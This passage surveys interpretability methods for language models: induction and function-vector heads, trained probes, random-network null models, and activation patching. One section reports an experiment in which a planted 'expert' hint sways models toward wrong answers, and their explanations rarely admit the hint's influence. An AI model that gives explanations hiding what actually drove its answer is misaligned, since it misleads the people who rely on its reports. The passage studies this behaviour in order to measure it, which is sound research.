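If the patch raised the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, for example, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. Even a model with no induction heads would have a top 2%, so this cut-off is better for comparing groups of heads than for showing that a mechanism exists. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

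This correlation seems to explain much of the apparent effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy in larger models. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of induction heads with their averages, accuracy fell further than when they did the same to random heads. But when they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

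In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for late-token loss, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. The difference shrank as models grew. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so evidence from small models would not have settled which kind matters more.

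The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, but heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks will naturally tend to affect another. The results still count against the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models, since induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did no better than random ones. But the function-vector explanation is less complete than the one it replaced, because it identifies heads by their effect without describing an algorithm such as "find what followed this token last time and copy it".

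Da Silva and colleagues added function vectors to prompts that contained no worked examples. In theory, this should give the same accuracy as providing the examples, but results varied greatly across the 36 models they tested. The researchers question the assumption that a handful of heads carries the task in every model.

Induction heads do matter in larger models when the answer is in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that a model can predict only from earlier parts of the same sequence. Ablating the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context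 Learning* that removing high-scoring induction heads makes a model worse at recalling a list in order than removing random heads does.

Even copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each of its small models and compared the damage with what removing random heads did. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the induction head. In the smallest model, the copying measure fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

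A high score on the probe doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the heads that score highly. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on text mixed with short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, which is almost the same input the probe uses. This reliably increased activity in the models' induction heads but did not consistently improve their few-shot performance. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer also caused the largest relative drop in performance in the models trained only on natural text. Training on the repeated sequences seems to have spread induction over more heads, so that the models depended less on any few of them.

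### Whether induction heads matter earlier in training

Induction heads could still have helped few-shot learning develop, even if it hardly depends on them in a finished model. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores earlier, but none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise around when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Their alternative explanation is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

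The evidence for the stepping-stone idea is again about timing, and testing the idea requires changing the training. Şahin and colleagues did this with two models of a billion parameters each. They trained one normally. For the other, they gave no training signal on any token that completed an already repeated pair, so learning to copy such pairs would not lower its loss.

Their main control was a third model in which they ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model could continue repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, but the model trained without the copying signal could do so only 13.3% of the time. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens they ignored rather than how many.

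They then tested the two main models on 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer rather than a copied one. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples. Given "cognac: Paris, tequila: Mexico City, champagne:", a model might output "Paris" just because it is one of the two answers in the examples. They therefore ran a second version of the tasks that excluded examples sharing the correct answer.

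| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal training | Training without the copying signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The normal model lost about a quarter of its accuracy without this shortcut. Both models began to improve on the second version at similar points in training, although one never went through the sudden formation of induction heads. Function-vector heads still formed in the model trained without the copying signal.

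This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require that burst, but induction may still play a part, because some copying remained. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's, and one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues also ignored near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This cut copying accuracy by 89%. Yet when no example shared the answer, the model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed. All these models were small and had low accuracy, so larger ones might develop differently.

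How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares a standard transformer with two others. One starts shallow and gains copies of its own layers during training, and the other applies the same block of layers several times. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although function-vector heads remained important in all three. Results from standard transformers may therefore not carry over to newer designs, even when the training data are identical.

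### Other ways to pass the probe

A model that outputs B after [A][B] … [A] may have reached it in several ways, and some of them involve no induction head. In most cases a change to the prompt can tell them apart:

| Why the model might output B | Change to the prompt | Result if this explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| B is a common word | Remove the earlier [A][B] | B stays about as likely |
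| B often followed A in the training text | Give A an unlikely successor, as in "Harry Grunnings … Harry" | The model still outputs "Potter" |
| The model favours any token already in the prompt | Keep the same tokens, but move B so that it no longer follows A | B stays about as likely |
| The model matches meanings instead of exact tokens | Replace the first A with a synonym or translation | The model still outputs B |
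| The model matches several tokens at once | Use [X][A][B] … [Y][A][C] … [X][A] | The model prefers B to C, even though C followed A more recently |
| Several heads share the work | Vary the type of token and the distance between the copies | Different heads score highest on different versions |

The standard probe uses random tokens, which largely rules out the first two explanations, since B is no more likely than any other token and the model has probably never seen it follow A. An output score on natural text doesn't rule them out, because repeated phrases tend to be common phrases.

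Testing a head on random tokens can't rule out that it matches by meaning. A head that matches "chien" with "dog" will also match "dog" with "dog", so it passes the exact-match test, as the translation head in Olsson and colleagues' study did. A high score on random tokens therefore shows that a head can match exact tokens, but not what it usually does on ordinary text.

Exact matching of a single token may be quite rare on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that the classic induction pattern accounts for less than 2% of attention on prose, and that heads doing induction there match more than one token. The pattern can still matter, since a small amount of attention in the right place can decide a prediction. But a head that scores 0.9 on random tokens does not necessarily spend 90% of its attention on induction in other text.

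Work shared among heads is the hardest of these possibilities to detect from prompts. A division of labour is likely if different heads score highly when the distance or the type of token changes, but heads that score highly throughout may also contribute different things. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives an example from off-by-one addition, where the prompt contains sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and the model has to infer that it should add one to each answer. The responsible heads resemble induction heads but pass on a function, "add one", instead of a token, and each contributes a different piece of it. Researchers have to ablate heads together as well as singly to confirm such a division, because other heads can compensate for a missing one.

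The most informative probes are prompts for which two explanations predict different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built one from invented words. The prompt states that "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", gives some examples, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions should output "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example will output "wug-or-um", although both would get the same mark on most few-shot tests.

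Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia 12B copied while the smaller Qwen3 1.7B applied the definitions. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention to the conflicting ending "-um", the preference changed most in the models that copied, while blocking attention to the word "many" had the larger effect in those that followed the rule. Disabling the five heads that pushed hardest for the copied answer shifted the balance between the two answers but did not remove the preference. A small set of copying heads therefore explains only part of the copying, even when the output clearly shows that a model is copying.

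## Trained probes, null models and matched controls

A lens turns an activation into scores over words, so it can only show things that the model's vocabulary has a word for. A trained probe doesn't have this limit, because the researcher chooses a property, labels some examples, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation.

To look for France this way, someone might write 400 prompts that each hint at a country without naming it, half of them hinting at France, and record the residual stream at layer 20 on each prompt. A linear probe computes

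P(France | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score into a probability. The fitting procedure leaves the model frozen and adjusts only w and b, so as to make the average of −log(probability of the correct label) as small as possible. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on a separate set of prompts.

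Activations at neighbouring tokens are very similar, so if tokens from one passage end up in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well just by recognising the passage. Likewise, if a cue such as "champagne" occurs in both sets, the probe may only have learned to detect that cue. A better test is to fit it on prompts about champagne and the Louvre, then try it on prompts about baguettes and Napoleon.

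If the probe passes that test with 95% accuracy, that shows the country is present at layer 20. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers collected many such results between 2016 and 2019, on properties like syntactic category and sentence length. But the probe's accuracy depends only on the activations at layer 20. It would be the same if someone deleted every later layer, so it can't show that the model uses the country to answer.

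### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe may also do some of the work itself. A flexible enough classifier could memorise which words go with France, even if the model had never connected them. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, the control task. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "champagne" might always count as 1 and "Louvre" always as 0. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

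selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe might score 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, while a larger neural-network probe scores 97% and 92%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 35 points for the linear probe and 5 for the larger one. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about the model.

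Selectivity is still a fact about reading the activations from outside. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to find out whether the model itself depends on a property. The researcher fits a probe, scales w to length 1, and removes that direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The rest of the model then runs on what is left. Deleting many directions does some damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. They also checked whether restoring the property repaired the damage. Probe accuracy poorly predicted how much the model relied on a property.

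In the champagne example, the researcher would delete the country information from layer 20 and check whether the Paris-minus-Rome score falls further than it does after random deletions. This is a much more direct test of the two-step claim than the 95% accuracy was.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

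Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an early transformer from Google. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for a relationship with whether the review was positive. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with this label at the usual significance level, and a simple probe did better than guessing on sentences it had not been trained on.

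Some of the correlations may well be luck. If a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers at the 0.05 level, and none of them has anything to do with sentiment, the expected number of false positives is

12 × 50 × 0.05 = 30

If the 600 tests were independent, the chance of getting no false positives at the 5% level would be 0.95^600, or about 4 in 100 trillion. In practice the layers resemble one another, so a component that passes a test by chance in one layer is likely to pass in the next. This makes a chance result look like a consistent pattern across depth.

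The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. With 300 sentences, this raises the correlation a component needs for significance from about 0.11 to about 0.23.

But luck can't easily explain why the probe works on new sentences, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove that result. The salmon's brain presumably received nothing from the photographs, whereas a transformer with random weights does process its input. "Wonderful" and "terrible" start as different vectors, the random layers scramble them in a consistent way, and the averages at the final layer still differ. The probe has found real information about the sentence, but that information came from the text and the network did not compute it.

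Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers often have a language model describe what each feature responds to, then score the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that these scores were similar for trained and random transformers in many settings, across a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the models. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also similar.

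A random transformer can easily have a feature that responds to the word "champagne", and that description of the feature would be accurate. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a pattern someone can describe, but not that the model learned the pattern. Because the average score doesn't separate learned patterns from artefacts, these results don't show that all features in trained models are artefacts.

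### Null models and what each one tests

Since a random network can pass so many tests, Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on null models, which keep much of the original set-up but lack whatever the researcher claims to have found. Researchers can choose from several null models, depending on the question they want to answer.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result need any training at all? |
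| Trained word vectors, random layers | Do the trained layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain? |
| Random weights in one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| A random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on the particular coordinates the model uses? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method do as well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations? |
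| A partly trained checkpoint | Does the result appear before the model has finished learning the behaviour? |

A null that is a severe test of one measurement can be useless for another. One such null applies a rotation Q to the activations h. A linear probe with weights w can be refitted to the rotated activations and get exactly the same scores, because (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so it will pass or fail along with the original. The logit lens can't be refitted, so it would fail on the same activations. Before running a null, it helps to check whether its result could differ from the original.

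The comparison itself needs no assumptions about bell curves. The researcher measures some statistic T, such as probe accuracy, on the trained model and on B null models, then calculates

p = (1 + number of nulls with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

If the trained model were drawn from the same distribution as the 20 random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 21, so it would come first by chance one time in 21. With B = 20, a result that beats every null therefore has p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one null ties with it or beats it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 nulls, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

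Twenty nulls are enough for one test, but 600 tests with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 11,999. The researcher can instead run the whole search on each of 20 random networks, record the strongest correlation from each, and check whether the strongest correlation in the trained model exceeds all 20. This requires only one comparison, and it accounts for the number of tests because the search covers 600 correlations in every network, random or trained.

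Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film-review sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than the probes on randomised BERTs, though a lead was clearly emerging in the later layers. Comparing with random guessing had made the evidence look far stronger than it was, although the result does not prove that BERT does nothing with sentiment.

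The second task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe classifies each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but most of it is already in the initial word vectors.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Some researchers have taken success at this as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. The null model here kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. By the last layers the gap was about 25 standard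 deviations, but it was that large only because the random networks all scored nearly the same. The trained layers do add some information about location, but much of it is already in the word vectors.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network "a very low bar". A random network lacks nearly everything a trained one has, so beating it doesn't favour any particular account of what training produced. A probe for France would surely do better on a capable model than on a random one, but both the two-step account and the association account predict this.

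### Four ways to go wrong

A 2026 revision of the same paper sorts the errors into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the researcher used too few prompts or runs, and the result would change with more.
- Misspecification: none of the explanations that the method can produce fits the model well. A linear probe may fail to find a country that the model stores in a nonlinear form.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
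- A mismatch between the estimand and the claim: probe accuracy becomes "the model uses France", for instance.

Collecting more prompts would only make the estimate of the France probe's accuracy more precise. Even with 400,000 prompts instead of 400, that accuracy would still measure only how well the probe decodes.

Méloux and colleagues attribute most of the problems to non-identifiability. For probes, though, the mismatch between measurement and claim seems to explain more. The probe on random BERT correctly shows that an observer can decode sentiment from the activations. The mistake is to then say that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

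### A cue with a known effect

To support a claim that a model uses a variable, a control has to remove that variable and leave as much as possible of everything else intact. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built a set of such controls to test whether a model's explanation of an answer it has just given draws on what caused the answer.

To introduce a known influence on the models' answers, the experiment added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, where X was always a wrong option. Compared with their answers to the same questions without the sentence, the models chose X more often, by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B. When asked why they had chosen X, the models rarely credited the expert. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 1.8% of cases, Llama-3.2-3B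 in 0.4% and Qwen3-8B in 6.4%.

The silence is ambiguous. Perhaps the model makes up a justification from the answer alone, or perhaps the cue shapes the explanation without appearing in it. To separate these, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and compared two versions of the prompt, one where the expert recommends X and one where the expert recommends another wrong option, X′. The readout was the model's next-token probabilities at the point where the explanation begins. Call these p for the original prompt, p′ for the version with X′, and p* for the original prompt after an edit to the activations. Then

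Δ = (p* − p) · u / (p′ − p) · u, where u = log p′ − log p

Δ is 0 if an edit has no effect and 1 if it moves the probabilities as far as changing the cue itself does.

### Attribution and transport

Attribution is a method for finding the parts of the model that carry an effect. In earlier work with a different cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind from the same layers. So the method can find a large effect when there is one.

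On the explanation, the top components did 2.42 times as well as matched random ones on one set of questions. On an independent set the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set, and the effect was also too small compared with its spread. The likely alternative is that some components matter for producing any fluent text, so they will score well on any measure that depends on text. Matching on layer and kind doesn't fully rule this out, since two heads in the same layer can differ greatly in general importance, so the doubt would have remained even if the top components had passed.

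In the transport test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run where the model answers into the run where it explains, which moved the readout by 0.194. As a control, copying from a run in which the cue named a different option, X′, moved it by 0.189. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the explanation picks up the cue, because nearly all of the movement came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue named.

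Part of this was due to a bug. The comparison prompt was shorter because it had no cue sentence, so activations from the cue landed on unrelated words. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length, saying that the expert "did not conclude what the answer is", fixed the alignment. The difference between the two cues was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A cue recommending an option that didn't exist produced an effect ten times the real one, again with no sign that the particular option mattered. These figures come from 40 questions on one model, and they don't rule out a genuine effect about 2% as large as that of changing the cue.

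### Scrambled labels

The most thorough test used a fitted direction, much as a probe does. For question i, let d_i be the difference between the activations under the two cues. Everything about the question itself cancels out, which leaves

d_i = β_X′ − β_X + noise

where β_X is the contribution of a cue that names option X. Least squares over many questions gives an estimate of β for every option, and the direction for a new question is β_X′ − β_X, scaled to length 1. On questions outside the fitting set, these estimates explained 94–97% of the variation in the differences. By the usual standards of probing, that is an excellent result.

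Decoding worked best at the second and third layers, presumably because the cue is easiest to decode soon after the model processes its words. Eftekharizadeh chose these layers solely for their decoding performance, before looking at the effect of any edit. One edit erased the activation's component along the direction, at the last token before the answer. The other replaced that component with its value under the other cue.

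For comparison, there were two kinds of control direction. One was random, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure after scrambling which options the cues had named. To pass, the real direction had to have an effect clearly different from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. (A third condition required the control's effect to lie within ±0.10. That is over 35 times the largest real effect in the main three models, so it could hardly fail.)

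In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had a small effect (Δ = 0.0028, interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which was larger than the random direction's in all three repetitions. However, the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of this effect, so using only the random control would have overstated the evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

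The reason lies in how the fit works. Whatever labels it receives, least squares builds its directions out of the recorded differences:

direction ∝ c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_n d_n

Scrambling the labels changes the weights c_i but not the d_i, so the scrambled direction still points along things that change when someone edits the cue sentence. A random direction drawn from the general spread of activations will mostly reflect other things, such as differences between questions. The random direction shows the effect of deleting a typical piece of the activation, while the scrambled direction shows what this procedure would find with the wrong labels. The scrambled edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result either.

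But the same algebra suggests that the control may be stricter than it seems. The options named by the cue account for about 95% of the variation in the d_i, so a scrambled mixture of the d_i still consists mostly of real differences between options, and erasing it may remove some of the information about the cue. If it does, the result shows that the effect isn't tied to the specific pair X and X′, but not that it is unrelated to the cue. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur together in the data, which Eftekharizadeh gives as a separate reason for calling the comparison a stress test.

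Anyone who fits a direction for France could use this control by shuffling which prompts count as French, refitting, and making the same edit with the new direction. If "Paris" still changed to "Rome" most of the time, the success of the original edit would be little evidence that the original direction represents France.

### The one model that passed

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. The cue moved its answers by only 30 points, less than half as much as in the 3B model. But the cue was almost as easy to decode, with 94% of the variation explained, compared with 95% in the 3B model. Decodability is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a variable drives behaviour.

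On a preliminary set of questions, erasing the cue direction in this model had an effect of 0.0018 that was distinguishable from zero. On the final set, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero, so a paper based only on the preliminary set would have reported an effect that the final set did not support.

Replacement, however, passed. Its effect was 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16–23% of it. But the edits were not the same size. Replacing a component changes the activation by

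edit size = |(h under X′ − h under X) · v|

and the real direction v is fitted to point along exactly that difference. It therefore gets a bigger edit almost by construction, about three times as big as the scrambled direction's and twelve times as big as the random one's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit of equal size would reproduce very roughly half of the real effect, and the pass would be in doubt. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and the imbalance together, and did not rescale anything after seeing the result.

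A further problem affects all four models. Because the answer stays at X, changing the cue to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer instead of agreeing with it. An effect on the explanation could come from either change.

### Why failure means "not established"

Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a failed control would count only as "not established". This is the right reading because the edits changed only one direction, at one token, in one early layer. The cue sentence stayed in the prompt, where attention heads could still attend to it directly while the model wrote its explanation. A model could therefore rely heavily on the expert's opinion even if its output hardly changed when one copy of that opinion was removed.

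It is also unclear whether the test would have detected real use. A deliberately large edit changed the written explanation, so the editing works, but at the strength used in the tests the text almost never changed. In one repetition on Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons were exactly zero.

Explanations from Qwen3-8B can be used to check the test. On questions where the model had resisted the cue, 17% of its explanations mentioned the expert, and those explanations must have drawn on the cue somehow. If the same edits had no effect on them either, the problem would be with the test.

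## What patching and ablation can establish

An edit along a fitted direction can fail because the fit was poor. Patching a whole head or layer avoids this problem because the researcher copies its entire output from a run on another prompt instead of fitting a direction. The result still depends on the experimental setup, and it supports a causal claim only under assumptions that researchers can't check with a single patch.

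### Running a patch

For the champagne prompt, the researcher does a clean run on the original sentence and a donor run with "prosecco" in place of "champagne", then redoes the clean run with one part's output replaced by its output from the donor run. The part's score is how far Paris's lead over Rome falls. The researcher repeats this for each of the other parts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of donor determines what such an experiment can find.

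Patching can only detect parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With prosecco as the donor, it detects the parts that deal with the drink or its country. A donor prompt about the currency of the country that makes champagne would detect the parts that determine which fact the model retrieves, and a French translation would detect the parts that represent the language. A part that signals "the answer is a place name" does the same thing for champagne and prosecco, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

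The direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Noising copies from the donor run into the clean run, as above, and tests whether the clean value is necessary for the answer. Denoising copies from the clean run into the donor run and tests whether the clean value is enough to restore the answer. Suppose the donor is "The currency of the country that makes sake is", and that "Paris" requires both France and a request for a capital. Noising the part that carries France destroys the answer "Paris", but denoising it doesn't restore "Paris", because the donor run still lacks the request for a capital. If two heads can each supply "Paris" alone, noising either one leaves the answer unchanged, while denoising either one restores it.

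Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out the exact gap between the two. Write Y(r, p) for the score when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the patched part takes its output from prompt p. Then

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, donor) − Y(donor, clean) + Y(donor, donor)

This is an interaction, which measures how much the part's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It tends to grow as the two prompts become less alike. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small in both ways on the indirect-object task. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John, then stops before naming the person John gives a drink to, so the right next word is "Mary". The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the donor only swapped the names. When the donor used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and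 in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A list of the "most important heads" can therefore depend heavily on the donor and the direction of copying.

Ablation needs no matched donor, but it does need a replacement value: zeros, the part's average output, or its output on some unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show why this choice can matter even for a head in the last layer. Before the final multiplication, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with its length. If ablation changes that factor from S to S′, the logit of the right answer changes by

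(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15 and a head that contributed 0.5 now contributes nothing. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23, and the head seems to have been lowering it. These numbers are invented, but Rushing and Nanda saw this reversal when they replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M with zeros.

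The choice of score can also change the conclusion. If Paris and Rome are the only candidates, a patch that cuts Paris's logit lead from 5 to 3 lowers its probability from 99% to 95%, while one that cuts the lead from 3 to 1 lowers it from 95% to 73%. The logit difference falls by the same amount in both cases, and a score that counts only changed answers would register neither patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall and compared how strongly two scores pointed to the last token of the subject. With one type of donor, their ratio for that token was 4.33 when they scored by probability and 1.22 when they scored by logit difference. With random noise instead of a real donor, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. A researcher who scored the same patches by probability would therefore attribute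 more of the recall to that token.

### Three assumptions behind a causal reading

Suppose a patch does what the two-step account predicts. Lin and Liu (2026), who found no section on identification assumptions in any paper they audited, list three conditions for reading such a result causally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*:

1. The tested parts cover all the causal paths.
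2. Patching does not activate a path that is dormant on an ordinary run.
3. The score reflects the property the researcher makes a claim about.

A large enough patch covers every path, but the result is then trivial. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying a layer's entire residual stream, at every position, has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, provided the two prompts line up token by token. Copying any layer in full from the prosecco run therefore makes the model answer as it does for prosecco, whatever that layer does. Smaller patches give more information about location but leave other paths open. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's position alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the model still uses the other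 word from the original review.

The condition on the score fails when the score can change for some other reason. Paris might lose its lead over Rome because a patch favours Italian words in general, without replacing any representation of a country. It would help to check that the same patch also changes answers about a national language or the currency of a non-euro country, since replacing the country's representation should affect them all.

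### When a patch works through an inactive path

A layer holds a lot besides the country, so researchers often patch a single direction in it. They take a vector v of length 1 and replace only the component along v:

h_new = h + (v · h_donor − v · h) v

Many researchers find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can produce the intended change through a path the model doesn't normally use.

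This can happen when v mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later parts of the model. The activation along the dormant direction is the same on both prompts, but changing it would affect later parts. Patching along either direction alone has no effect on later parts. Patching along v transfers some of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

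Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network normally gives this output for an input of 5, but the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1.

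Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit in 2022. In their account, S-Inhibition heads signal which of the two names is repeated, mainly by its position, and Name Mover heads use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the two groups of heads, but DAS found a direction there that seemed to carry the position signal.

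| What they patched | Share of the right name's lead removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of that direction the layer's output can depend on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part the Name Movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
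| Residual stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the disconnected part, and patching the entire activation slightly helps the right name. In the residual stream after layer 8, all three patches give similar results, as one would expect of a direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so DAS can evidently find such directions in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

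### The reply, and what survives it

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their best argument uses the three-unit network, where the third unit is obviously the correct direction but fails the same test. Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives 5. Patching along only the part of that direction the output can depend on, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains. Because the test rejects a correct direction, failing it can't establish that another direction is wrong. Wu and colleagues hold that directions with a disconnected part are normal in distributed representations, since nothing forces the activations to avoid directions that later weights ignore.

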